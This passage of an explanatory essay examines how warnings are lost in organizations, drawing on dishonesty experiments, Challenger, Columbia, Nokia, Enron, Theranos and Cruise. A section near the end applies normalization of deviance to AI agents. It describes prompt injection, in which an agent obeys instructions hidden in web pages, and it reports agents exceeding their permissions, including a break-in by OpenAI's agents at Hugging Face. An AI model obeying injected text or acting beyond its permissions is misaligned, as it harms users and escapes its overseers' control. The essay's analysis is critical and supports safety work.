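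By then all five original authors had reported finding no benefit from signing first, in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). Their earlier conclusion had already led some companies to change their forms.

Other results have failed without any finding of fraud. In one of the most cited experiments on cheating, which Ariely co-wrote, a moral reminder led people to claim 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than others did. Twenty-five laboratories later repeated it. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those who received the reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that chance could easily explain. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, retested the idea that people judge a decision's ethics by how it happened to turn out. The replication's main preregistered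 analysis did not confirm the original finding. (In a preregistered study, researchers commit to their methods before they see the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.)

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, based on seven large preregistered studies, concludes that effects in dishonesty research are likely smaller than researchers have reported over the past decades. Its tests found that written promises to be honest may help, but only slightly.

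Without the Gino and Bazerman paper, there is little experimental support for the idea that watchdogs overlook misconduct that worsens gradually. The idea may still be true, and its intuitive appeal probably helped the paper persuade people.

Evidence that a person's own lies can grow has fared better. The Harvard findings and the retraction don't concern Sharot's experiment, and three of its four authors worked at University College London, not with Ariely at Duke. Still, the brain results come from a small sample, and independent laboratories need to confirm the behavior using different payment rules. Welsh's studies don't depend on data from the disputed papers, although their remedy of focusing people on risks draws on earlier research that Gino co-wrote. Köbis's team made its data and materials public, so others can check its evidence, which counts against a gradual path to corruption.

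### Whether followers copy their leaders

A person whose lies grow may not make anyone else dishonest. *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?* (d'Adda, Darai, Pavanini and Weber, 2017) tests a leader's influence more directly. The researchers set up small firms in a laboratory and chose the leaders at random, so any effect could not come from dishonest people seeking out a dishonest boss. Both what leaders said to their group and how they distributed money among its members affected how much the followers cheated.

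This supports the view that leaders shape how their subordinates behave. But the leaders influenced people by speaking to them directly and paying them, which is more forceful than a small lie that staff hear about later. If these influences matter most in companies, an honest leader who pays people to meet impossible targets could do more harm than one who exaggerates but rewards accurate reports.

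Teams may also influence their leaders. In a follow-up study by Grosch, Mueller and Rau (2025), female leaders acted dishonestly when they expected most of their team to report dishonestly. A leader who joins a company with lax habits may therefore adopt them. An investigator who finds dishonesty at every level of such a company could easily conclude, wrongly, that the leader started it.

*Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) reports that people also copy their peers. An actor in a room of volunteers cheated conspicuously by claiming to have finished an impossible amount of work within moments. Others then cheated more if the actor seemed to belong to their own group, and less if the actor seemed an outsider. The paper concludes that people respond to the social norm that someone else's dishonesty implies. This would be strong evidence for the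 third link if it came from other researchers, but Gino and Ariely are among the authors, so it needs independent confirmation.

Newer experiments suggest that colleagues have a weaker influence. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, a preregistered Hungarian study, people's cheating increased more when it also produced money for charity than when their partner behaved dishonestly. The seven studies on honesty oaths found no credible evidence that feeling committed to another person makes people more dishonest.

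The charity result may be relevant to companies that see their work as a benefit to humanity. In those companies, the appeal to higher loyalties that Ashforth and Anand describe could spread dishonesty even if the leaders never lied. The experiment involved dice and small donations, so it provides little evidence of how strong such an excuse would be when a mistake could hurt people.

### Why people avoid delivering bad news

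In experiments on withheld bad news, unlike those on dishonesty, the person with the news usually has nothing to hide. Rosen and Tesser (1970) had volunteers learn of a phone message for someone who had not yet arrived, telling him to call home for either good or bad news. The volunteers were more willing to tell him about the good news than the bad, even though they had not caused the news and would lose nothing by passing it on. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance the MUM effect, after "keeping mum about undesirable messages."

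A volunteer could pass on the request to call home without saying that the news was bad, much as a manager might tell the board about a model's tests without mentioning that two were never run.

People have some reason for this reluctance. In eleven experiments, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) found that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger is plainly innocent. In one experiment, another person told volunteers the result of a random draw, and volunteers who had lost liked that person less. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected and weaker when people knew that the messenger meant well.

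An unexpected failure shortly before a launch is the kind of news that should make a messenger unpopular, and the kind decision-makers most need because they have not planned for it. An executive could reduce that unpopularity by making clear in advance that testers who find problems are helping. In the earlier calculation, this would lower the personal penalty for speaking up without changing the chance that the report alters the decision.

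These studies support the fourth link as a description of behavior, since people do filter unwelcome information. They don't support the claim that leaders' deception causes the filtering, because these volunteers hesitated without any deceptive leader.

None of these experiments tests whether people withhold more after discovering a leader's deception. In a simple design, a researcher could form small teams, each with a leader who reports to an outside judge. Half of the teams would learn that their leader had misreported an earlier result. One member of every team would then find a fault in the team's product and decide whether to tell the leader. If fewer members spoke up in the teams that knew about the lie, that would be the first direct evidence for the central step in the claim. A second version, in which members could also write to the judge, would show whether those who kept the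 fault from their leader would still report it to someone else.

### From a short task to years in a company

Random assignment lets an experiment establish a cause. If randomly assigned groups face the same temptations in different orders and cheat at different rates, the order caused the difference. A single good experiment can also disprove a universal rule, and Köbis's result is enough to reject the idea that serious corruption always starts with small acts.

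The size of an effect is much harder to carry over from the laboratory to a company. Volunteers in Sharot's experiment judged 60 jars in about a quarter of an hour, with no time to reflect, consult anyone or worry about discovery. A chief executive may mislead the board twice in one year. If discomfort with lying fades through quick repetition, it could recover over those months, and the second lie might feel as uncomfortable as the first. But long gaps could also make the second lie easier, by giving the leader time to build up excuses or colleagues time to forget what the company used to consider acceptable.

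Gino and Bazerman's volunteers could win at most $25 beyond their show-up fee, and a wrong approval could cost them $5. Volunteers in most such studies are also strangers who don't expect to meet again. In a company, a reputation for lying can end a career, which should restrain people who would cheat in a laboratory. But an employee who delivers bad news has to keep working with the person who receives it, so the reluctance that Rosen and Tesser observed could be much stronger there. It could also be weaker among safety testers, because their job is to report faults and colleagues may blame them if an unreported fault causes harm.

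Company leaders are rarely chosen at random. Founders choose themselves, boards choose their successors, and both choose many of the people around them. When Grosch and colleagues assigned leadership at random instead of letting people choose it, they found no significant difference in how women and men responded to the role. Findings about randomly chosen leaders may therefore not hold for people who sought the job.

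Volunteers also usually stay until the session ends, while employees can resign. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers regularly object, and 15 of them leave after learning that a leader misled the board. The share who object falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent, even though none of the 85 who remain has changed. Surveys of the company before and after would show the growing silence that the claim predicts. To find out why it grew, the researchers running the surveys would need to follow the people who left.

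## How warnings were lost at NASA and Nokia

NASA's records show that engineers and managers dealt with the same space shuttle fault for more than eight years before *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, then collected memos, test results and testimony from every level of the program.

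Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) made the idea of normalization of deviance widely known. In her account, people who notice a departure from the standard study it and find a reason to carry on. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

### How a damaged seal became acceptable

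The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments that crews joined at the launch site. Each of these field joints had two rubber O-rings, about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, to keep hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup for the first, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch either.

A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joint's metal parts apart. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected it to push them together. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a better design. In a 1979 memo, they wrote that Thiokol's position was "completely unacceptable" and that the joint violated industry and government practice for O-rings. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo, and Thiokol apparently never received a copy.

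On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level readiness review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials approved a waiver. Several managers testified that they still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases.

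After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5 percent and kept flying, so there was now a permitted maximum for damage that the design did not allow.

NASA had also raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. The higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty, which could let hot gas reach the rings. Inspectors had found a problem in only one field joint during the first nine flights. After the pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions had a field joint problem. Thiokol and NASA knew about the side effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each joint passed its leak test.

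In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature yet. Gas got past primary rings in two field joints and heated a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, but said the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." An 18-page briefing at Marshall mentioned the cold. For the top-level review in Washington, the briefing was cut to one page, which left out temperature.

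Three months later, a primary ring in another type of joint, at the booster's nozzle, failed to seal at all. It lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until NASA had fixed the problem or found good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

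In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the joint. When the Rogers Commission asked why, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy later called the closure an error. Because of it, nobody raised the constraint in the final reviews.

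Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why such warnings failed to alarm people. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without. Some were weak, because they came from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, as when Thiokol blamed the January 1985 damage on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Others became routine, and engineers began to see frequent damage as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

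The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last flight. If each flight had a 12 percent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, so the record was consistent with a very dangerous shuttle.

Some engineers did not accept the risk. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice president in writing that a failed field joint could kill the crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the slow progress of repairs. Ebeling later testified that he had thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors but had not said so "to the right people."

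### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures at the launch site to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol estimated that the O-rings would be at 27 to 29°F when *Challenger* launched the next morning. That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

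The engineers had some strong evidence. In a laboratory test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal parts as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Boisjoly had also inspected the boosters from the January 1985 flight and seen jet-black grease where gas had leaked. But someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. NASA repeatedly asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not.

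The managers saw no clear link between temperature and damage because they looked only at flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights, using data the managers already had. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had heat damage in the field joints, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

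Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching. Mulloy argued that the data did not change NASA's reasons for thinking the joint safe. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy later acknowledged that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted NASA to wait until April, though he said people had taken the remark out of context.

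Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive then decided to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

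Lund said he reversed his position because he felt that evening that he had to convince Marshall the booster was not ready to fly, whereas Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was. He testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. According to Mulloy and Hardy, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, had already told his boss that he opposed the launch. "You don't override your chain of command," he said later, as quoted in Boisjoly's *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*. In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept urging Mulloy and Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, to delay.

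Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program. They discussed the bad weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that his level of management had the authority to settle the question and had done so. Neither Aldrich nor his superior, Jesse Moore, learned of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The Rogers Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

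The engineers at Thiokol voiced their warning, but their own executives reversed it, and Marshall's managers did not pass on news of the dispute. A survey of how freely engineers spoke to their supervisors might have found little wrong.

### Mistake or misconduct

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer." It also criticized Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems internal instead of reporting them upward. Many readers inferred that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls this kind of explanation for business wrongdoing the "amoral calculator" model.

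Vaughan began with a similar view, and chose *Challenger* because she wanted another example of organizational misconduct. She spent the first year assuming that managers had broken NASA's rules, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). In the thirteenth month she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed them all. She started again, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. She concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct."

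In Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance, NASA's staff thought they were following the rules, and outsiders saw deviance only after the accident. People often use the term to mean almost the opposite, that staff got used to breaking rules they knew they should follow. Vaughan's account implies that a warning can be lost even though nobody lies, and that an honest chief executive would not necessarily prevent it.

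Production pressure is part of Vaughan's explanation. NASA depended on annual funding from Congress and had to show that the shuttle could fly regularly and cheaply. Vaughan argues that people absorbed these demands into their idea of good work, which she calls a culture of production. NASA still stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it was less willing to stop for an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Boisjoly was harsher about his employer, Thiokol. He writes in the Online Ethics Center's *Ethical Decisions* that its management let nothing interfere with making and shipping boosters.

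The other part is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how an organization's structure, and its dependence on others for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, even when nobody is keeping a secret. Senior reviewers at NASA relied on analysis by project engineers who had already judged the erosion acceptable. Each review passed on that judgment with fewer of the original doubts, as when the 18-page briefing became one page.

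Some evidence fits Vaughan's account poorly. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, and Marshall did not. Vaughan also writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history. But John Young, the chief astronaut, called it "the secret seal," and chief engineer Milton Silveira said he would have insisted on a new design had he known in 1982 that the backup was unreliable. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" and that the record reached the final review. The Rogers Commission found no such warning in *Challenger*'s readiness papers and called the contradiction disturbing, but did not accuse him of lying.

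Boisjoly did make such an accusation against his own managers. In *Telecon Meeting* he calls the private discussion unethical and says Thiokol's written case for launching contained a lie, because it cited an "engineering assessment" that no engineer had made during that discussion. Some points under that heading, such as that cold rings harden and take longer to seal, came from the engineers' own charts. If the managers were dishonest, it was in suggesting that the engineers supported launching.

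Boisjoly's 1986 testimony was milder. He said then that he had had his say and that managers had a right to decide. He wrote the harsher account after a bitter falling-out with Thiokol, and he describes the company's treatment of him in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. Mason told investigators that the remarks by Marshall's managers had made little difference to him.

Vaughan's theory explains the years of gradual acceptance better than it explains the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's executives had heard specialists say plainly that the launch was unsafe. Mulloy may have believed the question was settled when he phoned Aldrich, but leaving it out of the conversation was still a failure of candor.

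### Columbia repeats the pattern

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as *Columbia* returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, much as it had accepted O-ring erosion.

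Cameras had recorded the impact, and worried engineers wanted military satellites to photograph the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how managers turned them down after concluding, without adequate data, that the damage would only need repair after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) identified three separate requests for images and found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal Lund had described. Photographs might have mattered, since the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough.

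After *Challenger*, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible for the launch decision, and others retired early. It also began tracking recurring faults and opened its senior reviews to engineers. But its new central safety office never got the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and local safety offices still got their money from the programs they were supposed to check. Vaughan concludes that NASA replaced people and changed procedures but left the deeper causes in place.

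The same failure recurred under different managers, which is good evidence against blaming a few dishonest individuals. The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker evidence because she worked for the board as a researcher and writer. Investigators who already knew her account of *Challenger* may also have noticed the similarities more readily than the differences.

### Fear at Nokia

NASA's managers mostly believed the shuttle was safe, but many middle managers at the Finnish phone maker Nokia knew their products were in trouble and were afraid to tell their bosses. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy studied Nokia's decline between 2005 and 2010, drawing on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

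Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and Nokia needed much better software to compete with it. Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and they pressed middle managers to deliver new phones quickly without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and of rival groups inside the company. They worried that admitting a delay would make them look incapable or unambitious, so they withheld bad news and promised too much. One told researchers that promising more, or promising it sooner, was a way to get resources.

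These reports made top managers overconfident in Nokia's software. The managers kept demanding new phones on short schedules and neglected the slower work of building a better operating system. Vuori and Huy found that few top managers knew enough about software to spot an unrealistic promise. The optimistic reports also made the next demands seem reasonable, so both groups helped keep the problem going.

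Nokia fits the claim about deception better than NASA does, because its leaders were not fully candid about the competition and its staff fell into organizational silence. But Vuori and Huy trace that silence to fear of superiors, and do not report that staff became quiet because they had caught their leaders deceiving someone. Their account is closer to Morrison and Milliken's theory, in which silence can develop without anyone lying.

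The interviewees were looking back on Nokia's famous failure, and may have found it easier to blame frightening bosses than to admit to poor technical decisions. The study also didn't compare Nokia with another company. Steve Jobs had a reputation for frightening his staff at Apple too, yet Apple beat Nokia in smartphones. Fear may do less harm when a leader understands the product well enough to notice what people leave out.

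### Normalization of deviance in AI

In 2025 and 2026 some software experts began to apply Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or sending email with little supervision. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), by security researcher Johann Rehberger, is concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and an agent that reads the text obeys them. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let agents act on unreliable output and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

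The programmer Simon Willison took up the argument in *2025: The year in LLMs*. He worried about people, himself included, who let coding agents run commands without asking for approval. The more often nothing goes wrong, the more normal this seems, and Willison warned that it could lead to a disaster like *Challenger*. Neither he nor Rehberger had anything like Vaughan's archive. They could see what companies released and how people used it, but not how doubts inside a company turned into approval.

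Normalization of deviance requires a standard that people can depart from, and agent security has one. Programmers have long known not to give software more access than it needs or run instructions from strangers. Someone who gives an agent access to private email and then lets it browse the web unsupervised departs from both rules, so the comparison with NASA is reasonable.

The standard is much less settled for catastrophic risks. Developers write most of the thresholds themselves and can revise them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company can avoid breaking a rule by loosening it before acting, much as NASA used waivers and new erosion limits to keep each flight within its rules. Outside evaluators who check only for violations would miss this loosening.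 They would also need to compare today's rules with earlier versions and ask why they changed.

Near misses are often harder to interpret in AI than they were at NASA. Engineers could take a recovered booster apart and measure the damage to an O-ring in thousandths of an inch. If an agent reads a thousand web pages without incident, the most likely explanation is that none contained hidden instructions, so the result is little evidence that the agent would resist an attack. Attackers can also change their methods when a defense works, unlike the hot gas that eroded the O-rings. Some signals are unmistakable, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. But when an agent exceeds its permissions and does no harm, people can easily take the outcome as reassurance, as they could with a slightly eroded O-ring.

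AI developers have far more data than NASA, which had flown only 24 shuttle missions. Millions of uneventful runs can show that an agent rarely fails under ordinary conditions. But they are poor evidence about conditions they did not include, just as 24 safe flights at 53°F or above were poor evidence about a launch at 29°F.

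## What investigators found at Enron, Theranos and Cruise

Warnings got lost at NASA and Nokia, although few people there seem to have lied. Enron, Theranos and Cruise are better cases for studying the effects of deception. Enron's finance chief pleaded guilty to fraud charges, a jury convicted the founder of Theranos, and Cruise admitted giving a federal agency a false record.

### Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A committee of three directors, led by the law school dean William Powers, reported on the causes the following February.

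Much of the trouble at Enron involved partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. Accounting rules allowed this only if an independent investor put in at least 3 percent of a partnership's capital. In 1997 Enron set up Chewco, a partnership run by one of its employees, with less outside money than that, but still left it out of its accounts. According to the Powers report, this error added $28 million to Enron's profits in 1997 and $153 million in 1999.

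In 1999 Enron's board agreed to let Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, run partnerships that did business with the company, despite the conflict of interest. The next year, Enron and one of these partnerships created the Raptors, entities that were supposed to cover Enron's losses if its investments fell in value. But the Raptors relied largely on Enron stock to pay, so they could not cover the losses when the stock and the investments fell together. Powers's committee found that the Raptors had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

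These events fit Fleming and Zyglidopoulos's theory of escalating lies, but do little to confirm it, because Enron was one of their examples.

Sherron Watkins, a vice president who worked for Fastow, sent an unsigned letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001, the day after chief executive Jeffrey Skilling unexpectedly resigned. She warned that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals" and questioned the Raptors' reliance on Enron stock. She met Lay a week later and advised him not to use the law firm Vinson & Elkins to investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals.

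Enron hired Vinson & Elkins anyway and agreed that the firm would not second-guess the accounting. In October the firm advised that no wider investigation was necessary, though it warned of bad publicity. Powers's committee concluded that the limits on the review had largely determined its result. The committee said that Watkins had some facts wrong but that her letter had identified problems with the Raptors.

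Others had objected before her. Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, told the committee that he had raised the conflict of interest with Skilling in March 2000, but Skilling remembered a conversation about McMahon's pay. McMahon moved to another job at Enron soon afterward.

The committee found that managers had kept important information from the board, but also faulted the directors for not examining what they did receive. One of the committee's three members had been a director when the board approved Fastow's role. In July 2002, a Senate subcommittee concluded that the directors had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004, and a jury convicted Skilling and Lay in 2006. Lay died before sentencing, so a judge vacated his conviction.

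### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2018 that the company's own analyzer had handled only about 12 of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered patients. The company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Holmes settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

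In his book *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou describes an earlier episode that closely resembles the first two links. In 2008, he writes, two executives told directors that Holmes had exaggerated revenue forecasts. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive but changed their minds after she pleaded with them, and the two executives soon lost their jobs. No court has ruled on this account.

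Carreyrou also reports that Theranos kept teams from discussing their work with each other and put its own devices and the commercial machines in separate laboratories. Holmes testified that the company had kept its changes to the commercial machines secret to protect its inventions. As a result, few employees could compare the company's public claims with what happened in every laboratory.

Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, testified that Theranos's devices often failed quality checks and that colleagues deleted outlying results. She raised this with her superiors, including the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, and resigned in 2014 after about six months. Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather George Shultz sat on the board, sent similar concerns to Holmes. Tyler has said that he resigned the same day Balwani answered him with a scornful email.

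When Carreyrou began asking questions in 2015, Theranos's lawyers threatened Shultz and Cheung with legal action. Shultz has said publicly that his family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Cheung wrote to federal laboratory regulators, who inspected Theranos and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Holmes later testified that she wished the company had listened to Cheung and treated her differently.

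In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of one count of conspiracy to defraud investors and three counts of wire fraud involving payments by particular investors. It acquitted her of the four remaining charges concerning patients and could not agree on three others concerning investors. The jury did not rule on how she had treated employees. An appeals court upheld her convictions in 2025. A separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients.

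Cheung and Shultz spoke up because of what they had discovered, so seeing a deception does not always silence people. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had warned Holmes before the 2013 launch that the tests were not ready. Investors, patients and doctors made decisions without that information.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, a San Francisco developer of self-driving cars. By 2023, Cruise and its competitor Waymo were running hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, and Cruise planned to expand to other cities. That August, California let both companies charge the public for rides throughout San Francisco. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the size of the company's fleet.

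The year before, someone had warned the California Public Utilities Commission in an anonymous letter that "employees generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public," Smart Cities Dive reported. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise. The commission received the letter nearly two weeks before it gave Cruise permission to charge for rides, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*.

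At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the Cruise car began to move again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 meters), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and stopped with a wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

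The car's software had lost track of the pedestrian and treated the crash as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have chosen this response because of complaints about stalled cars blocking traffic. *Cruise Robotaxi Whistleblower Claims Service Is Buggy, It Launched Too Early* (Nedelea, 2022) describes one incident in which several Cruise cars bunched together and blocked an avenue. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would not have moved on without checking what the car had hit.

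### Who at Cruise knew about the dragging

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise published the report in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

Cruise's contractors were probably the first to know that the car had dragged the woman. One who reached the scene that night saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and photographed the trail. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual message channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in an internal database by 2:23 a.m., but the law firm Quinn Emanuel could not determine which employees had looked at them.

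Cruise also had contractors in Arizona who assisted its cars remotely. When a Cruise employee interviewed them more than a week after the crash, one described seeing and hearing bumps and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) says that this team seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never settled what the team had seen. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of these two contractors, Cruise had cut its workforce. One contractor declined an interview and the other did not reply.

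Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath. He told a channel of 77 employees at 3:45 a.m. At 6:25 the chief operating officer passed the news to six senior leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt. Staff discussed it that morning at a crisis meeting of more than 100 people.

The most important fact about the accident, the dragging, reached the top of Cruise within nine hours, and the engineers reported it plainly. Around noon, engineering and safety staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record. That may have been a bad decision, but they knew about the dragging when they made it.

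The news spread less well across departments. Two employees who briefed city officials that afternoon learned of the dragging only when they watched the video with the officials. The chief legal officer told Quinn Emanuel that he had gone into a meeting with the DMV without knowing about the dragging.

### How a mistake became a deception

Soon after midnight, the communications team drafted a note for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, which the team believed at the time. Many news reports had blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan. Senior staff were desperate to correct them, and one senior employee wrote that the company was "under siege."

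By about 7 a.m., Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging and discussed whether to add it to the company's public statement. According to one participant, they decided that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already published. Well into the afternoon, staff kept giving reporters the false claim about the complete stop, along with a video that ended before the dragging. The claim stayed in their notes until 13 October, when a lawyer objected.

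At Cruise, an honest mistake led to deception, much as Fleming and Zyglidopoulos expect a first lie to. A company whose leaders are unwilling to correct themselves can apparently reach the later stages of that process without starting from a small lie.

### What Cruise showed and told the authorities

On 3 October, Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and then wait for questions. Employees called this letting the video speak for itself. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's account. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator.

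| Who Cruise briefed | What they saw on 3 October | Did Cruise mention the dragging that day? | When Cruise supplied the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No | No later request |
| NHTSA | Video that failed before the dragging | No | That afternoon |
| DMV | Disputed | No | 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | Nothing; the briefing was a phone call | No | 19 October |
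| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times | Yes, when they asked | Played in full at the meeting |

Cruise had prepared for questions about the dragging. In notes from a meeting just before the NHTSA briefing, a deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly." During the briefing, Wood's home internet connection failed, and one of the six Cruise employees present wrote afterward that the video had cut out before the car moved again. NHTSA did not ask about the dragging, and none of the six mentioned it.

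Most of the Cruise employees who attended the DMV meeting said that Wood had played the full video, though the connection was poor. The DMV said that the video had ended at the first stop, and one Cruise employee agreed. An examination of Wood's computer did not show which account was correct. Two interviewees, both repeating what someone else had told them, said that someone from the meeting had been relieved the DMV had not noticed. One of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet."

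The Public Utilities Commission's analyst said in a sworn declaration that Cruise had never offered to show her the video. The Cruise employee who had called her said he had offered and she had declined, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account. They agree that he didn't tell her about the dragging.

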